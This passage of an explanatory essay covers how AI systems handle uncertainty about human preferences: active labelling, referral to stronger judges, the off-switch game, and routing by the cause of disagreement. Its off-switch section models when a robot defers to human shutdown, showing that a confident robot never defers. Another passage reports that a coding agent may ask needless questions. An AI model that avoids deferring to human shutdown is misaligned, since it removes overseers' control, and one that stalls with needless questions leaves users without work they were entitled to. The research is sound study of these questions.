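The remedy is to give the program better hypotheses and let it choose which questions to ask. Suppose a developer knows that the votes split evenly and considers three explanations equally likely: everyone chooses at random, two groups hold settled, opposite views, or nobody has a preference. Assume that people answer honestly, don't remember their earlier answers, and decline to choose exactly when they have no preference. The mutual information between an answer and the explanation is then as follows.

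| Question | Expected information about the explanation |
|---|---|
| One anonymous forced choice | 0 bits |
| The same forced choice, put twice to one person | 0.25 bits |
| One choice with an option to decline | 0.92 bits |
| Two such choices by one person | 1.13 bits |

The starting uncertainty is 1.58 bits, so two answers from one person, with an option to decline, would remove most of it on average. Real people would provide less information because they remember their earlier answers and sometimes press the wrong button. Still, if the program is also trying to learn why people split, the rule that gives no value to another anonymous vote would give considerable value to a different question.

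### A failure on emotion labels

*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) tested selection by mutual information on a task where people often disagree. The dataset, GoEmotions, contains Reddit comments that three to five people had labelled using 28 categories of emotion. Inoshita and Ueno kept a language model fixed, put a small classifier on top, and drew 30 versions of the classifier from an approximate Bayesian posterior. In each of 20 rounds, they selected 500 more comments to label.

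Using mutual information to choose which comments to label produced a far less accurate classifier than choosing at random in all three runs. Final accuracies were 30%, 8% and 20% with mutual information, compared with about 45% each time with random selection and about 46% with selection by total entropy.

Inoshita and Ueno attribute mutual information's poor result to how the comments were chosen. The program concentrated on emotions that are rare in the data. It also chose 500 comments at a time without checking whether they were alike, so many of the labels may have been redundant. Inoshita and Ueno suggest methods that balance the categories or diversify each batch, but leave the tests for future work. Until someone runs those tests, the result is a reason for caution about one common way of using the rule, but not evidence that disagreement itself makes it fail on subjective questions.

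The problem may also be milder for preferences. A comparison of two replies has no rare answer, because swapping the replies swaps the answers. But rare topics could cause a similar problem if an ensemble's members disagree most about unusual requests and the program fills each batch with them.

Accuracy was a limited measure of success because it counts the most common label as correct, so it gives no credit for learning where people disagree. Another of Inoshita and Ueno's results suggests that mutual information discards useful information about disagreement when it subtracts the aleatoric estimate from the total uncertainty. Across 23 emotions, the average aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.49 with how often annotators disagreed. The correlation fell to 0.34 on the test data, and both figures are imprecise because there were so few emotions.

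### Choosing labels when people may legitimately differ

In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) trace such problems to three assumptions usually made in active learning: each example has one true label, the person asked will supply it without error, and every label costs the same. The two replies to the grieving user could violate all three, because there may be no single right choice, some labellers may misread the request, and careful labellers may need longer to decide.

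Their proposal, which they haven't implemented, changes each step of the process. The developer would train and test the model on the distribution of people's answers instead of one label per example. The program would choose both which examples to label and who should label them, and could request several labels for the same example. Some existing methods pick a particular annotator for each example or are designed to balance annotators' perspectives. For the two replies, a program might ask someone who usually favours directness and someone who usually favours reassurance, because their answers would reveal more than those of two people whose usual preferences were unknown.

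Gruber and colleagues also describe a 2023 method by Baumler and colleagues, which first trains a model to predict how much annotators will disagree. It then selects examples where the predicted entropy of people's answers differs most from the entropy of the main model's prediction. If people split evenly and the model gives the plain reply a 90% chance, the entropies are 1 bit and 0.47 bits, so the method would probably select the comparison. This catches false confidence that mutual information can miss. But entropy doesn't show which reply is preferred. If 90% of people prefer the comforting reply and the model gives the plain one a 90% chance, both entropies are 0.47 bits, and the method provides no reason to select the comparison. It would also stop selecting a comparison once the model correctly predicted an even split, again leaving the reason for the disagreement unknown.

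Another suggestion is to use language models as annotators, since they can output a distribution of answers, while a person usually gives a single answer. That would make labels cheaper, but Gruber and colleagues warn about the models' biases. A 50–50 split in a model's output would also be as ambiguous as one counted from people's answers.

The hardest step is separating legitimate variation from error. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers often reason in a circle, inferring from disagreement that a task is subjective, then treating the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective. A developer could do the same with the fifty–fifty vote, taking the split as proof that choosing between honesty and comfort is a matter of opinion, and therefore that the split is genuine. But the labellers might only have skimmed the replies. To avoid circular reasoning, the developer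 needs evidence beyond the vote count, such as whether the same people give the same answer again and can explain it.

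## Deciding when to ask a person

A system can stop and ask someone instead of lowering a reward or requesting labels for later training. People's time is limited, so developers want the system to ask only when the answer would help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies this idea to AI judges, models that check the work of other AI systems. A judge should ask for guidance when it needs to, so its confidence has to match how often the most reliable available overseer would agree with it.

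Even a well-calibrated judge needs another way to decide when to ask a person. If a vote splits evenly between the two replies about the father's diagnosis, a judge that gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, whatever caused the split. Some designs therefore distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. They refer a case to a person or a stronger model if epistemic uncertainty is high, but not if the uncertainty is aleatoric, on the grounds that nobody could reduce it.

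### Referring comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a system, with a stronger language model in place of a person. Their reward model compares two responses directly and outputs a lead, g, for one of them. It also outputs a number, u, which starts at 1 and grows as the comparison gets further from the training data. The final lead is g/u, so if g is 2.2, the response has a 90% chance of being preferred when u is 1, but an 83% chance when u is 1.4.

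Xu and colleagues treat g as the aleatoric part and u as the epistemic part. They refer a comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate model, only if u is above a threshold. They reason that a judge can do little about uncertainty inherent in human preferences.

The reward model was trained on 6,766 comparisons and tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a model can ignore misleading differences in style. The table shows the percentage of comparisons decided correctly.

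| Test | No referrals | Most uncertain referred | Same number referred at random | All referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% referred) | 87.3 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench (44.1% referred) | 68.0 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard part | 44.9 | 65.3 | 59.1 | 78.9 |

Referring uncertain comparisons to the judge works better than referring random ones, and it saves time even though the judge takes longer over uncertain comparisons. On RewardBench, referring the most uncertain 9% took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while random referral took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. The model's win rate on a test of open-ended requests was 28.1% without referrals, 29.8% with about 18% of comparisons referred by uncertainty, and 28.5% with a similar number referred at random.

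The judge decides every referred comparison, so the gap between the second and last columns comes entirely from comparisons that the system didn't refer. On RM-Bench, this gap is 6.2% of all comparisons, or about 11% of those not referred. The reward model therefore got at least that share wrong where the judge would have been right, but its uncertainty was too low to trigger a referral. A comparison can resemble the training data and still trigger a bias that the model learned from those data. An ensemble whose members share the bias would miss it too. Sending the judge a small random sample of the unreferred comparisons would reveal such errors. On RM-Bench, a sample of 100 would contain about 11 or more.

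Both benchmarks count one response in each pair as correct, so the results don't show what happens when people disagree. The judge can only pick the better response or report a tie. Xu and colleagues convert a tie into a 50% chance and interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. A judge that found good reasons for both the plain and the comforting reply could therefore report only a tie, without the reasons.

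### Two ways to misclassify a conflict

A referral rule can at least report disagreement. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) describes such a rule for a system that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system refers the image to a person or rejects it. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it reports that the expression is ambiguous. Otherwise it gives its best guess.

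The experiment used an ensemble of five image models and a dataset in which ten people had labelled each face. A rule with separate aleatoric and epistemic scores kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a rule with a single uncertainty score, while rejecting the same share of unfamiliar images. But the two scores were only partly separate. Both correlated with disagreement among the ten people, with rank correlations of 0.66 for the aleatoric score and 0.59 for the epistemic score. A face that people label differently will therefore tend to raise both scores, and the system may send it to a reviewer who can only add another opinion.

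A system that uses reward models may never ask a person about the conflict. If every member of an ensemble predicts 0.5 for the two replies to the grieving user, the rule treats the split as noise and the system doesn't ask. The system also doesn't ask when reward models are confident about a comparison that divides annotators, because both kinds of uncertainty are then low. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models trained on such rewards will respond from a single perspective.

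The opposite mistake is to treat a conflict as ignorance and keep asking. Suppose a chatbot assumes that the user prefers either the plain reply or the comforting one by 2.2 points. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of nine, so if the chatbot asks until it is at least 99% sure, it will stop when one reply has been picked three more times than the other. That takes about four questions on average if the user has one of these preferences, and nine if the user is torn and picks each reply half the time. In the second case, the chatbot ends up more than 99% sure of a preference that the user doesn't have.

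The chatbot could also consider that the user may be torn. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the probability that the user is torn rises to 79% after four evenly split answers. But careless answers would produce the same result. Asking once, with "I can't decide" as an option, would be quicker and less annoying for the user.

### Deference in the off-switch game

Asking is useful only if the answer is reliable enough. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain how much a particular action is worth to them. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

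Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's expected payoffs are

act: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

switch off: 0

defer to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Deferring is best here because the person would stop the robot whenever the action was harmful. If the person instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

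0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

Deferring is worth more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. A more confident robot should tolerate fewer errors. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.8 and deferring is worth 0.9 − e, so it should defer only if e is below 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

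A robot has reason to defer if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is good at choosing what they want. A similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors applies when people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) tested the role of the robot's uncertainty in 1,000 simulations, in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful, so this isn't a good solution.

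The developer's estimate of e depends on how much of the variation in people's answers they count as error, so the same fifty–fifty vote on the two replies can lead to different estimates. If the developer interprets the split as random error, e is 0.5 and deferring is worth 0.1, so the robot should act without asking. But if the labellers have settled, opposite views, each may know exactly which reply they want. For a decision that affects only one of them, e would then be 0 and deferring would be worth 0.6.

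We face a similar choice when interpreting one person's repeated answers. On the near-even kidney question that Boerstler and colleagues studied, two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time. If we assume that each person has one right answer and every departure from it is a mistake, e is about 0.11. A robot that is 90% sure would get 0.79 from deferring and 0.80 from acting, so it wouldn't ask. If mistakes explain only half of the mismatches and the rest do no harm, e is about 0.05. Deferring would then get the robot 0.85, so it should ask.

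### When there is no fixed utility to discover

These calculations assume that the action already has a definite value to the person before the robot asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a key assumption that the person acts, at least approximately, according to a utility function, even though the person can't write it down. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs and irrationality, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics. It still assumes that the person has a utility to act on. The nurse who remains torn between honesty and comfort may have no such utility for the two replies. If neither reply is better for her, she can't choose the wrong one, so her error rate is undefined.

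Benavoli and colleagues extend the game in two ways relevant to her case. In one, the person can't distinguish between options of similar value and chooses both. The payoff from deferring is then a pair of values, each reduced by a small penalty for imprecision. If the robot already knows the values, it should never defer then. This conclusion depends partly on the penalty, which treats an undecided answer as a drawback.

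In their other version, the person has several utilities at once. Suppose the plain reply scores 0.6 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and the comforting reply scores 0 for honesty and 0.6 for kindness. Each reply is better on one count and worse on the other, so the robot can't rank them. Deferring leads to one reply or the other, so it isn't clearly better or worse than sending either immediately. Benavoli and colleagues call the robot undecided in such cases. They expect it to defer more often with several utilities, because these are harder to estimate. But the robot still can't rank the replies when it knows each reply's scores and has nothing left to estimate.

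A chatbot may still have a good reason to ask someone how they want to hear bad news about their father, even if asking would provide no new information, because that is arguably the person's own decision. Flanigan and Si point out that adding up a person's values automatically resolves trade-offs and hides the conflict, which is another reason to let the person choose.

A defender of the off-switch game could include the value of letting people decide for themselves. If that value is 0.15 in the earlier example, deferring to someone with an error rate of 0.5 is worth 0.25 instead of 0.1, which is more than acting is worth. This defence works, but the 0.15 comes from a judgement about who should decide, and the developer can't estimate it by counting errors.

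*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two other objections. AI agents might not value learning, and even if they do, they might not be certain to learn our actual preferences. The second objection is particularly relevant when people are torn. A user who has to choose between two replies might form a preference while answering, or pick one just to end the conversation, and the chatbot might treat either answer as a preference the user already had.

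### Detecting disagreement and ambiguity

A system can respond to these situations differently only if it can tell them apart. *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, a 2026 paper, presents a model for choosing between "collect more annotators" and "preserve disagreement". If two people compare a pair of replies and split one–one, the probability that a person prefers the first reply is still very uncertain. With a uniform prior, its standard deviation is 0.22. If 100 people split evenly, the standard deviation is 0.05, so more votes would add little and the developer should keep a record of the disagreement.

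The model estimates the population's average preference and how widely preferences vary. Training adjusts the two outputs separately to keep them from duplicating each other. On artificial data with known answers, the model ranked comparisons by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than the baseline, and estimated aleatoric uncertainty about as well. On real comparisons that divided annotators, its two uncertainty estimates were less correlated than the baseline's. In a preliminary simulation with annotators left out of training, the rule sent comparisons in the predicted direction.

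This is better than treating every even split as noise, but two estimates can be uncorrelated and both wrong, and annotators may disagree for reasons other than their values. For example, the model in *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) has a related design, and its aleatoric output learns to match the entropy of the annotators' labels. A developer who used that output to decide when to preserve disagreement could end up preserving random clicks.

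Another approach is to examine the request instead of the answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* estimates how ambiguous a request is by grouping possible clarifications that have the same meaning and measuring the entropy of the groups. If the grieving user is equally likely to want information or reassurance, the entropy is 1 bit, and the chatbot can ask which one they want.

The paper explains how a chatbot's answers can mislead. The chatbot may give the same vague reply to both readings of a request, which hides the ambiguity, or reply differently to two wordings of the same reading, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. Across three benchmarks, the new method scored 63.3 at detecting ambiguous requests, compared with 60.9 for the best method based on answers and 50 for guessing. The improvement is small, but the new method generated 4 to 26 times less text.

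By design, the method excludes fully specified questions that have several valid answers. If the user had explained exactly why they were asking, the question would have only one reading and the entropy would be zero, even if labellers still disagreed about honesty and comfort. A chatbot that asked questions only when this entropy was high would miss that disagreement.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) train a classifier to predict ambiguity directly. They use it to decide how much to trust other uncertainty scores, which predict errors well on clear questions but much worse on ambiguous ones. Their system has one error predictor for each kind of question and weights the two by the predicted chance that the question is ambiguous. For some uncertainty scores, this improved the choice of which answers to withhold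 by more than 10 points on a standard measure.

Ordinary uncertainty scores were poor at detecting whether a question was ambiguous. For one language model, the six scores tested reached only 0.54 or 0.55 on a set of ambiguous questions, where guessing scores 0.5, while a classifier that used the model's internal activity reached 0.73. On questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, this kind of classifier reached only 0.60. Those questions are closer to disagreements about values, because rewording them wouldn't settle the answer.

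### Routing by cause

A developer could make a chatbot's response depend on why the chatbot is uncertain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar distinction for AI agents that carry out long tasks. An agent can fill some gaps in its plan by doing research, but others are questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions.

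Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request access or credentials in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Agents already ask for different kinds of help, but these figures don't show whether users who were offered a choice had a preference beforehand.

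The table compares the simple referral rule with a rule based on causes. The four rows from careless clicks to a torn user are cases with many votes in which the ensemble's members agree on 0.5.

| Situation | Rule based on two labels | Rule based on causes |
|---|---|---|
| Few votes, and the models disagree | Refer | Gather more votes |
| Careless clicks | Let it pass | Gather more careful votes |
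| Missing fact about the user | Let it pass | Ask about the context |
| Labellers with opposed values | Let it pass | Report the disagreement |
| User torn between two values | Let it pass | Return the choice to the user |
| Confident error shared by all models | Let it pass | Let it pass, unless a random check finds it |

Saravanan and colleagues provide a formal rule of this kind. If the share of people who decline to choose is above a threshold, the system asks for more information or abstains. If the share is below the threshold but persistent disagreement is high, the system personalises its response. Otherwise, it averages out the noise. Because the rule checks the share who decline first, it can overlook strong disagreement. Suppose 20% of labellers decline to choose between two replies, 40% firmly prefer one, and 40% firmly prefer the other. With the threshold of 0.15 from their simulations,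 the system would ask for more information, although 80% of the labellers have already made up their minds. A better rule could let the system respond to the same comparison in several ways.

The right response also depends on who receives it. A developer choosing a chatbot's default behaviour should know that labellers are divided between honesty and comfort. The grieving user probably has no use for that information and would benefit more from being asked what prompted the message. Offering them a choice between a plain answer and a gentle one is harder, because the offer itself suggests that an earlier diagnosis would have saved their father.

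Choosing a response based on the cause of the uncertainty requires more information than most systems have. Detectors of ambiguity and of divided opinion often do only a little better than guessing, so a chatbot that relied on them would often choose the wrong response. Asking every time isn't a good alternative, because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. But an unnecessary question about context usually takes the user only a few seconds to answer, whereas no one may ever notice a conflict that is mistaken for noise. Until detection improves, a reasonable policy would be to ask one question when the stakes are high, accept "I can't decide" as an answer, and not ask the same thing again.
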